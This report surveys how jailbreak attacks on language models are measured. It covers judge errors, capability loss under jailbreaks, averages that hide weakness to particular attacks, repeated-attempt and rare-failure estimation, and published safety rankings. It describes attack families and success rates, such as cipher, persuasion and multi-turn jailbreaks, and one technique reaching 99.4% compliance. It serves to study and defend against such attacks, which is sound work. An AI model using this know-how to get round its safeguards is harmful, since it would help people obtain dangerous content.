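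Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so its figures may be wrong. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts, which may have biased its scores in favour of that attack. When an attack produced several replies, phrase matching counted a success if any reply passed, while the classifier labelled one reply that a separate model had chosen. The comparison therefore reflects how replies were selected as well as how they were judged, though this doesn't change what the 31 translations contained.

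### Checking whether harmful content would work

Specific and convincing content can still be wrong. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, introduced BABYBLUE, a benchmark and set of judges that separates several questions which a single label combines. The HarmBench classifier and a language model without safety training first decide whether a reply appears to comply. Replies that pass go on to further checks, depending on the type of request:

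- A coherence check uses perplexity and penalises sentences that repeat one another.
- A context check measures what share of the people, places and things named in the request's background also appear in the reply.
- An instruction check runs any code in an isolated environment to see whether it works.
- A knowledge check compares factual claims with reference answers from human experts.
- A toxicity check tests whether text meant to harass is actually abusive.

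The coherence check covers fluency, and the context check covers part of relevance. Both checks are rough. For example, a reply that merely repeats the request would easily pass the context check.

To test BABYBLUE, Mei and colleagues had experts review 200 replies, of which 90 were harmful. Phrase matching flagged 55 harmless replies, the HarmBench classifier 40 and BABYBLUE 11. The classifier caught 70 of the harmful replies and BABYBLUE 68, so the extra checks removed 29 false alarms but also dropped two harmful replies. The checks could not recover harmful replies that the classifier had missed, because they only examined replies it had flagged. Half of the sample came from BABYBLUE's own dataset, which concentrates on cases these checks can handle, so the gain might be smaller on other data.

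The instruction and knowledge checks make sense for only some harms. A faulty program may be useless to an attacker, but a hateful message does harm whether or not its claims are true.

### When a jailbreak makes a model less capable

Many non-refusals are useless because the jailbreak makes the model perform worse. An earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 with requests in Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

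"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two experiments designed to separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness. One applied 37 jailbreaks to requests that Dolphin, a model without safety training, would have answered anyway. The other applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions for GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that produced the most non-refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of the answers. However, non-refusal was measured by phrase matching, which can count garbled replies as non-refusals. A jailbreak that garbled replies would have raised the non-refusal rate and lowered quality, so part of the pattern may come from the use of phrase matching.

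Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided harmful questions altogether, because it is hard to grade the answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. With A_base as the original model's accuracy and A_jail as its accuracy on the questions it answered under a jailbreak, the loss is

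T = (A_base − A_jail) / A_base

The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Under one automated attack, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8% of the problems. Other attacks barely reduced its accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and how much capability the model lost, and larger models did not lose less.

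More recent results differ on model size. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that required reasoning than on questions that mainly required recall.

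The choice of attacks may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks relied on ciphers, and a stronger model can decode ciphers that a weaker one can't. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, which lowers the measured loss. Opus 4.6 also had the advantage of extended thinking. Even so, its small loss means developers can't rely on a jailbreak to make the answer worse. It also means a low StrongREJECT score on a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one, because the attack may have failed only because the weak model wasn't capable enough.

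### Agreement between judges

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as judges, scoring replies from 1 for a hard refusal to 5 for full compliance. An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a reply 4 or more. The same three models were also the ones being tested, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds.

Four attacks succeeded, and all three judges gave each of the resulting replies at least a 4. The judges disagreed mostly over whether to give a 1 or a 2, which depends on whether a refusal acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative. That distinction matters to someone studying safe completions, but it doesn't change whether a reply counts as safe.

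The result is weak evidence about long conversations, because three of the four successes came in the first round and the fourth came in the second. After that, the judges were mostly scoring refusals. Each judge also received only the latest reply, so it could not have detected a harmless-looking reply that supplied the missing part of an earlier answer, or assessed consistency across replies.

Judges can also agree and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four trained judges with human labels for replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of prompting, including direct requests. If p is the share of judges that label a reply harmful, its measure of agreement is

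S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score S equals 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. For several kinds of request, S was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels, so a majority vote would not have corrected those errors.

On a set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, the judges did little better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on replies from a larger Gemma model.

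These figures don't describe replies in general. People labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful, so the obvious refusals were missing and the rest were unusually difficult. But flagged replies are the ones that determine an ASR. Of the 6,642 in the full set, people considered only 1,437 harmful. StrongREJECT's classifier had matched human labels well in 2024, but on different models and attacks. (Some of the newer attacks involved thousands of attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm.)

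### What human labels need to cover

A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to show that it can compare attacks. Suppose an attack really succeeds on a share α of requests. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, the reported rate is

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

If a fiction attack succeeds on 30% of requests, and the judge catches 60% of those successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 21.5%. If a translation attack succeeds on only 10% of requests, but the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the measured ASR is 36%. The weaker attack then looks much stronger, and researchers can detect this only if they measure both of the judge's error rates separately for each attack.

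The human labels have to cover the attacks, languages, models and kinds of harm in the study, as well as replies that are hard to judge, such as stories, translations, empty promises and broken text. They also have to include replies that the judge called safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured false alarms in detail, but its sample could not show how much harm the first classifier had missed. People labelling replies from long conversations also need to read the earlier messages.

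The definition of a successful jailbreak needs to match the claim being made. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether a model complied, even if the instructions it gave would not work, whereas the experts who reviewed BABYBLUE's results checked for real harm. A judge that predicts the compliance labels well may be poor at predicting the experts' judgments of harm.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the whole procedure, including any step that picks the best of several replies, and repeating the validation when the judge's underlying model changes. Their own study made such a change, using Qwen3-30B to apply the StrongREJECT criteria that Souly and colleagues had validated with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The earlier validation doesn't establish how accurately Qwen3-30B applies the same instructions.

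## How an average safety score hides weak robustness

Researchers usually average thousands of reply labels into one safety score. They may average over direct and adversarial prompts, attacks, requests, and repeated attempts at one request. Even when a judge labels every reply correctly, each kind of averaging can give a model with a serious weakness the same score as a model without it.

### Mixing direct and adversarial prompts

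Many safety tests include both direct requests and jailbreak prompts. If a share w of the prompts are direct, and a model is safe on a share D of those and a share A of the adversarial ones, its safe-response rate is

S = w · D + (1 − w) · A

Suppose a test has 900 direct and 100 adversarial prompts, so that w is 0.9. (The figures in this table are invented.)

| | Safe on direct prompts | Safe on adversarial prompts | Score | Score with equal weights |
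|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 93.1% | 69.5% |
| Model B | 94% | 85% | 93.1% | 89.5% |

A one-point change on the direct prompts affects the average score as much as a nine-point change on the adversarial ones. Both models score 93.1%, although jailbreaks work on Model A four times as often as on Model B. Model A is the better choice for people who ask directly, since it gives 9 unsafe replies to the 900 direct requests and Model B gives 54. A developer choosing between them needs the rates for both direct and adversarial prompts, and no single set of weights would suit every purpose.

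The same thing happens in real studies. The eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 26.8% under written criteria. When they included the requests sent without any attack, the average fell to 24.7%, though the models and attacks were the same.

### Averaging over attacks

Suppose a researcher tries five attacks on a model. Four never work, and one succeeds on 90% of requests (again, invented figures). The average attack success rate is 18%, the same as for a model on which each attack succeeds 18% of the time. But an attacker who knows which attack works can succeed on 90% of requests. Adding five more useless attacks to the test would halve the average to 9% without making the model any safer.

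Nguyen and colleagues report a similar spread for Vicuna-7B. Under written criteria, the eight attacks succeeded on 47% of requests on average, but rates for individual attacks ranged from 6% for low-resource languages to 100% for persuasion.

Success can vary as much within a single attack, because most attacks have settings, such as the template for the prompt or the number of rounds of revision. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call each combination of settings a variant and object that papers often report only a few of them. They propose two further figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best variant with the mean of all the variants tested:

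VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 when all variants do equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one tested variant succeeds.

Their main example is an automated-search attack on Mistral-7B. They used three templates, based on role-play, logical argument and claimed authority, and allowed one, two or three rounds of revision, which makes nine variants. On 100 harmful requests, the mean ASR was 39.7% and the best was 69%, so

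VSM = (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425

The variants' mean success rate is 42.5% lower than that of the best variant. At least one variant succeeded on 88% of the requests, including 19 on which the best variant failed. The tests also included 36 variants of an attack based on disguised wording.

| Attack and model | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.425 |
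| Automated search, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Disguised wording, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Disguised wording, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Disguised wording, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.842 |

An attacker who tried all 36 variants on Llama-3.1-8B would get an answer to 43% of the requests, although the model looks fairly robust by its mean ASR and even by its best ASR.

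Maple and colleagues consider the best ASR worth reporting, but it can understate what an attacker can achieve because it is measured with the same variant for every request. Someone who cares about one particular request can try variants until one works. Readers also can't work out union coverage from the separate success rates. Five attacks that each succeed on 18% of requests could together cover anywhere from 18% of requests, if they all succeed on the same ones, to 90%, if they all succeed on different ones.

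Both measures have weaknesses. VSM, for example, depends on which variants the researchers include. Counting only the three-round variants on Mistral-7B would have given a mean of 59% and a VSM of 0.145, because the weaker one-round and two-round variants account for most of the gap.

Union coverage also reflects both the variety of templates and the number of attempts. Maple and colleagues argue that different templates break different requests, but they did not run the best template three times for comparison, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain. If each template had succeeded on a random selection of requests, the union after three rounds would have been about 93%, but it was 88%. This is little evidence that each template works on different kinds of requests, though an attacker still gains just as much by trying all three.

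### The strongest tenth of jailbreaks

Goodness@0.1 also lets the best attack differ from one request to the next. OpenAI (2024) used it in the system card for its o1 models, the safety report published with them, and defined it as the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. The evaluator ranks the jailbreaks by how well they work on each request and averages the model's safety against the strongest tenth. The final score is the mean over all requests.

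Suppose an evaluator tries 20 jailbreaks on each request and exactly two succeed, with the two varying across requests so that every jailbreak succeeds equally often. The model would resist 90% of attempts on average, even though every request could be jailbroken.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average safe-response rate | 90% |
| Best ASR of any one jailbreak | 10% |
| VSM | 0 |
| Union coverage | 100% |
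| goodness@0.1 | 0% |

No single jailbreak looks dangerous, and the VSM gives no warning because all 20 perform identically. Yet every request has a jailbreak that works.

The difference can be large. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini (2025) reported a goodness@0.1 of 0.37 for GPT-4o, and scores between 0.97 and 1 on three other sets of jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the plain share of replies that were not unsafe in each harm category, rather than a score against the strongest tenth of jailbreaks, and GPT-4o scored between 0.937 and 0.981. The prompts and automatic graders may also have differed, so the change of measure may not explain the whole gap. But a reader who saw only the later figures could not have known that the strongest jailbreaks had worked so well.

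OpenAI has since gone back to a worst-case measure. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaces the older test with one in which attackers adapt over several turns, and reports a "worst-case defender success rate". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives that rate for different numbers of attack attempts. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt.

### Averaging over requests

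An average over requests normally gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much harm an answer could do. In a hypothetical test with 190 requests about fraud and 10 about weapons, a model that refuses every fraud request but answers half of the weapons requests scores 97.5%. If the evaluator averages the two categories' scores instead, the result is 75%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state which method they used, but neither average would show that all the failures concern weapons.

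Requests also differ in how likely the model is to answer them. Because its replies are partly random, a model may refuse a request 99 times and answer it the hundredth. Two requests that it refuses on the first attempt can therefore carry quite different risks, and a test with one reply per request won't show the difference.

### Repeated attempts

If an attack on a particular request has probability p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

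P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts. The increase comes entirely from the extra attempts.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and averaging p over requests before using it gives misleading results. The average p is 0.01 in all three invented cases below.

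| Success probability per attempt | Broken in 1 attempt | Broken in 90 | Broken in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every request | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| 0 for half, 0.02 for the other half | 1% | 42% | 50% |
| 1 for one request in a hundred, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The chance P that repeated attempts break a request rises more and more slowly as the per-attempt chance p grows. For the same average p, uneven values across requests can therefore only lower the share of requests broken. Calculating P from the average p overstates the risk from repetition, although testing each request only once understates it. With a single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, anywhere from 1% to 60% of requests could be broken after 90 attempts, and only repeated tests of the same requests can narrow that range.

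Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They sent it 50 direct requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each, at their software's default temperature. In the main part of their study, the model replied once to each request, and none of the three judges counted any reply as a success. With 100 replies per request, phrase matching counted a success on 100% of the requests, the classifier on 80% and the written criteria on 50%.

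Some of the replies counted in the 100% figure were incoherent, so the 50% figure is more informative. One of the researchers also read replies informally and found a harmful one for about 42% of the requests, which suggests that most of the successes under the written criteria were real. For those requests, the training had made a harmful reply unlikely but still possible.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for decisions about deployment. Ten replies would help identify requests that a model often handles inconsistently, but a failure with a probability of 0.01 per reply would appear in less than 10% of such tests.

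The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues first gave a fiction attack on Vicuna one reply per request, and allowed an attack that rewrites its prompts up to 25. The fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests and the rewriting attack on 64%. When they allowed both at most five replies, the rates were 66% and 16%. (They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.)

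### Estimating rare failures

Very rare failures take many repeated trials to measure. If a researcher sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 50 clean replies, the rate could therefore still be about 6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean replies, and a widely used model writes far more replies than that. Recent studies try to estimate such rates from smaller samples.

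Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how p varies between requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They estimate its shape from n attempts at each request, then predict the ASR for a larger number N:

ASR_N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR_n) · (n/N)^α

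The parameter α describes how the probabilities are distributed near zero. When α is small, many requests have a p very close to zero and the ASR grows slowly. For example, if an attack has broken half the requests after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 75% after 1,000 attempts when α is 0.3, but only 60% when α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) They also found that on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that only altered the surface form of prompts did worse than a more sophisticated one at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

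However, the formula approaches 100% as N grows, whatever the value of α, so predictions far beyond the data will be too high if a model would never answer some of the requests. The method also treats the attack, the reply and the judge's label as one random process, so it extrapolates the judge's false positives along with the real successes.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures over many different prompts instead of many attempts at the same ones. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

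R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unsafe response, 10,000 prompts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, but a test of a few hundred prompts would probably find none.

Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a small test set may not contain any. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability to a score,

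ψ = −log(−log p)

and use a result from the statistics of extreme values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. They assume that the scores belong to the type called Gumbel, for which the highest score to expect among n prompts rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers.

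They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

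Developers can use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to anticipate failures after release, but not to support a precise claim that a model is safe. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they fail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of particular words or set answers, which takes less compute than sampling full replies but is less direct.

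Another approach is to sample more efficiently. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals to direct more of the remaining computation to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in a failure. They identify these replies from the model's internal activity, which an outsider who can only send prompts can't see. They then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

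These methods estimate how likely a failure is, whereas most attacks aim only to produce one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that these are different tasks. A search that eventually breaks a model shows that a weakness exists, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

### Limits of worst-case figures

A worst-case figure covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Union coverage can't fall as researchers add variants, so a model tested with 36 variants will tend to look worse than the same model tested with nine. With Goodness@0.1, adding attacks can make a model look better. In the invented case above, two jailbreaks out of 20 worked on each request and the score was 0%. Adding 20 useless jailbreaks would enlarge the strongest tenth from two jailbreaks to four, and the score would rise to 50%. Developers can't meaningfully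 compare their worst-case scores unless they used the same attacks.

These figures also rise as the attacker makes more attempts or uses more computation. Almost any model may fail eventually, so a claim that an attack "can break" it means little without the number of attempts. The computation per attempt also varies, because some attacks need thousands of calculations or calls to other models before they send a single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, and sending the plain request equally often to show how much more the attack achieves than repetition alone.

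Judge errors distort a count of broken requests more than they distort an average. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, they add at most one percentage point to an average. But a researcher who counts a request as broken when any of its 50 replies is flagged will count 39.5% of requests as broken even if every reply was harmless. With 100 replies per request, the figure is 63%, so the informal reading of the Llama 2 replies matters a lot.

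The results from Maple and colleagues contain a partial check of this kind. In 24 of the 36 variants tested on Llama-3.1-8B, the judge flagged none of the 100 replies, so false alarms on those replies were very rare at most. All 97 successes came from the other 12 variants, whose replies may have been harder to judge. People could check those 97 fairly quickly.

### Choosing a figure for a decision

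An average is the right figure for some decisions if the prompts resemble those the model will receive. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took a broad sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs before any other safeguards act. A company can use this figure to estimate how often ordinary users will see such content, but it is little help in judging what a determined attacker could get, since jailbreaks are probably a small part of ordinary traffic.

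The reverse mistake is to read a score on difficult prompts as a failure rate in normal use. OpenAI warns against this in the same document, because it built its harder tests around cases that earlier models handled badly.

| Decision | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| Estimating how many unsafe replies ordinary users will receive | Average over representative conversations |
| Checking whether a new version has become less safe | Rates on a fixed set of prompts, with direct and adversarial prompts kept apart |
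| Choosing which attack to defend against next | ASR for each attack, with equal numbers of attempts |
| Finding requests that need more refusal training | Union coverage, with the list of requests behind it |
| Deciding whether to release a model that could help with a catastrophe | Success within a stated number of attempts by attackers who adapt, with people checking each apparent success |

Even an attack success rate (ASR) of zero should be reported with the number of trials when it informs a release decision. No successes in 50 attempts and none in 50,000 both give an ASR of zero, but the first is compatible with a failure rate a thousand times higher than the second.

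## Published safety scores compared with their breakdowns

A company choosing a chat model may have to rely mainly on published safety rankings, most of which give each model a single score. Several organisations launched such rankings in 2026. Some also break the results down by attack, type of harm or number of attempts, and these breakdowns can change which model looks safest.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

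*Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, introduces the Safety Index, a ranking based on five evaluations. Four are public: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques.

The index uses two rates. The refusal rate, R, is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the compliance rate, C, is the share of harmless requests that it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything on an alarming subject loses points. Artificial Analysis combines the two rates in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives R more weight because the harms are so serious. In an arithmetic mean with weight w on refusals, the score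 would be

S = w · R + (1 − w) · C

In a harmonic mean, which punishes a low value on either side, it would be

S = 1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/C)

The weight and the type of mean both affect the ranking. The invented models below show what happens when w is two thirds.

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
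| 85% | 90% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0% | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |

The top two models tie on the arithmetic mean, although one refuses three times as many harmless requests and the other answers three times as many harmful ones. A model that refuses everything still scores 66.7% by this measure, which is too low to top the ranking but too high for an unusable model.

The refusal rate is an average over direct and adversarial prompts, so it can hide a weakness to jailbreaks. In the combined score, a modest improvement on harmless requests could also offset that weakness.

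The first version of the index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right reply is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. It plans to add deception, sycophancy and malicious use of software tools, among other subjects, in later versions. The first version's narrow scope makes replies easier to label, but it also removes many of the cases in which a safe completion would be better than a flat refusal. A high rank is therefore little evidence that a model handles sensitive but legitimate questions well.

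### Models with and without filters

Many developers run a separate classifier alongside their chat model to block harmful requests or replies. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers, because the test is meant to simulate a motivated attacker, who could download the model and run it without them.

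This is a sensible way to compare misuse risk, but it means the index compares some filtered services with unfiltered models. A hospital that planned to run an open-weight model behind its own filter would need to test the two together. A researcher studying how well a proprietary model has learned to refuse would need requests blocked by the filter to be counted separately from those the model refused.

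### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working code and ran the resulting 30 attacks on ten models. Every attack used requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Mean ASR | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
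| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 of 30 |

The mean success rate describes GPT-3.5 Turbo fairly well, because every attack succeeded on at least half the requests. But it is misleading for GPT-OSS-120B, where two of the 30 attacks account for almost half of the model's total. Those two succeeded on 82% and 51.1% of requests, while the other 28 average about 5%.

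GPT-OSS-120B's mean attack success rate (ASR) is less than a third of GPT-5.1's, but an attacker who knew the best attack on each model would succeed on 82% of requests against one and 94% against the other. Fang and colleagues warn that a single robustness score can hide "large pockets of vulnerability".

The two models also have different weaknesses. The attack that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but always did on Qwen3-14B. One broad family of attacks succeeded on average 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap between the two models' means would have been wider if the test had included more of these attacks and narrower if it had included none.

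The same problem affects the check on the reproduced attacks. Their ASRs differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ignoring sign, and individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. Positive and negative differences cancelled out, so the signed average was only +0.26 points, which makes the copies look nearly perfect.

These results come from one set of requests, one judge and each attack's default settings. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. GPT-4o may also judge some attacks more accurately than others, as other judges have done. Most of the original papers tested their attacks on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so a rate of zero on GPT-5.1 may only mean that an attack needed adjusting. The large differences between attacks on each model are probably real, but the exact order of the attacks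 is less certain. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

### A model that ranks second

Newer models can also rank well overall but do badly under attack. Arena, a company that began as a University of California, Berkeley research project, published its first safety ranking of agents in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real user conversations with AI. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an isolated test environment, and other models judged whether the agent had actually helped.

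The agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a test by the research organisation FAR.AI in which Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under one simple technique. Arena and FAR.AI used different requests and set-ups, so the 99.4% can't be compared directly with Arena's 8.4%. Still, someone who saw only Arena's ranking, or only FAR.AI's figure for direct requests, would have thought Kimi much more robust than it is.

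Arena also reports the share of requests that models complied with at least once in five runs. By this measure, the average rises from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash's rate rises from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every request had had the same 44.2% chance of success in each independent run, about 95% would have succeeded at least once. MiniMax's failures must therefore be concentrated on certain requests, and it refused nearly a third of all requests in all five runs. A developer could use the list of failed requests to decide what to train on next.

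Agents complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool and 2.1% of the time when they began by replying in words. An agent that is about to refuse has no reason to use a tool, so this difference doesn't show that writing first makes an agent safer. 凤凰网科技 also reports that in 29.5% of cases the model refused only after it had acted once. A judge that read only the final message would label these cases as refusals, even if the earlier action had done some of the harm.

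Arena calls the ranking a preview. No user pressed the agents further after a refusal, and Arena has not yet tested proprietary models the same way.

### Publishing the gap

Some benchmarks report how much a model's safety falls under attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs a family of tests called AILuminate, which covers 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* puts each model's ordinary safety grade beside its score under jailbreaks. MLCommons uses the same grading rules for both, so a change in the rules can't explain the difference, which it calls the Resilience Gap:

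G = S_plain − S_jailbreak

None of the 39 models MLCommons tested scored as well under jailbreaks as without them. MLCommons reports this gap for each hazard as well as overall.

A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. If one model's safe-response rate falls from 98% to 80% and another's falls from 60% to 55%, the first has the larger gap, 18 points against five, but is safer in both conditions. Readers therefore need both scores as well as the gap. The gap also covers only the attacks in the test, which were already public and widely known.

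The models in the published results for this version are anonymous. Anonymity may make developers more willing to take part, but buyers can't use the results to choose between products. MLCommons also labels the jailbreak benchmark a draft release.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful tasks from AILuminate in styles drawn from the humanities, keeping the intent of each task. This tests whether models refuse the harmful aim itself or only its familiar wording.

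Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The difference between the two success rates ranged from 55 percentage points in one direction for Gemini 3 Pro to 35 points in the other for Amazon's Nova Lite. A test limited to single messages would therefore have been a poor guide to how these models behave in longer conversations. (Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary tests miss such problems.)

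### What developers report in system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, but they sometimes change the measure between models. OpenAI, for example, moved from a worst-case measure to an average and back. The GPT-6 Astra card reports rates for different numbers of attempts, which are more informative than a single worst-case figure because they show how protection falls as an attacker keeps trying.

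A developer's report can also add detail that an outside ranking leaves out. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model at the time because it had the lowest score on a risk index. The same issue reported that Anthropic's own audit found the model safer than its predecessors but somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks. A model can be the safest in a group and still have a weakness that matters to a particular user.

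Results from different companies are hard to compare because each chooses its own tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described developers' choice of safety benchmarks as generally narrow and idiosyncratic. It cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It also objected that outsiders often could not check the results of external tests, citing a UK government institute that had reported on five models without naming them.

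The Future of Life Institute (2025) cites the EU's code of practice for AI developers in its comparison of eight developers' use of external testers. The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or suitable evaluators can't be found. It also calls for giving evaluators adequate access, which can include versions of a model with the fewest safety measures. Testing such a version alongside the public one would show how much protection comes from the model and how much from the filters around it.

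Some independent testers already publish separate results for each risk. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, while GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical weapons is 1.4%. Gray Swan keeps its prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the results harder for others to check. The rates also don't account for repeated attempts. If an attempt succeeds 5.7% of the time on average, up to about 44% of requests could succeed within ten independent attempts.

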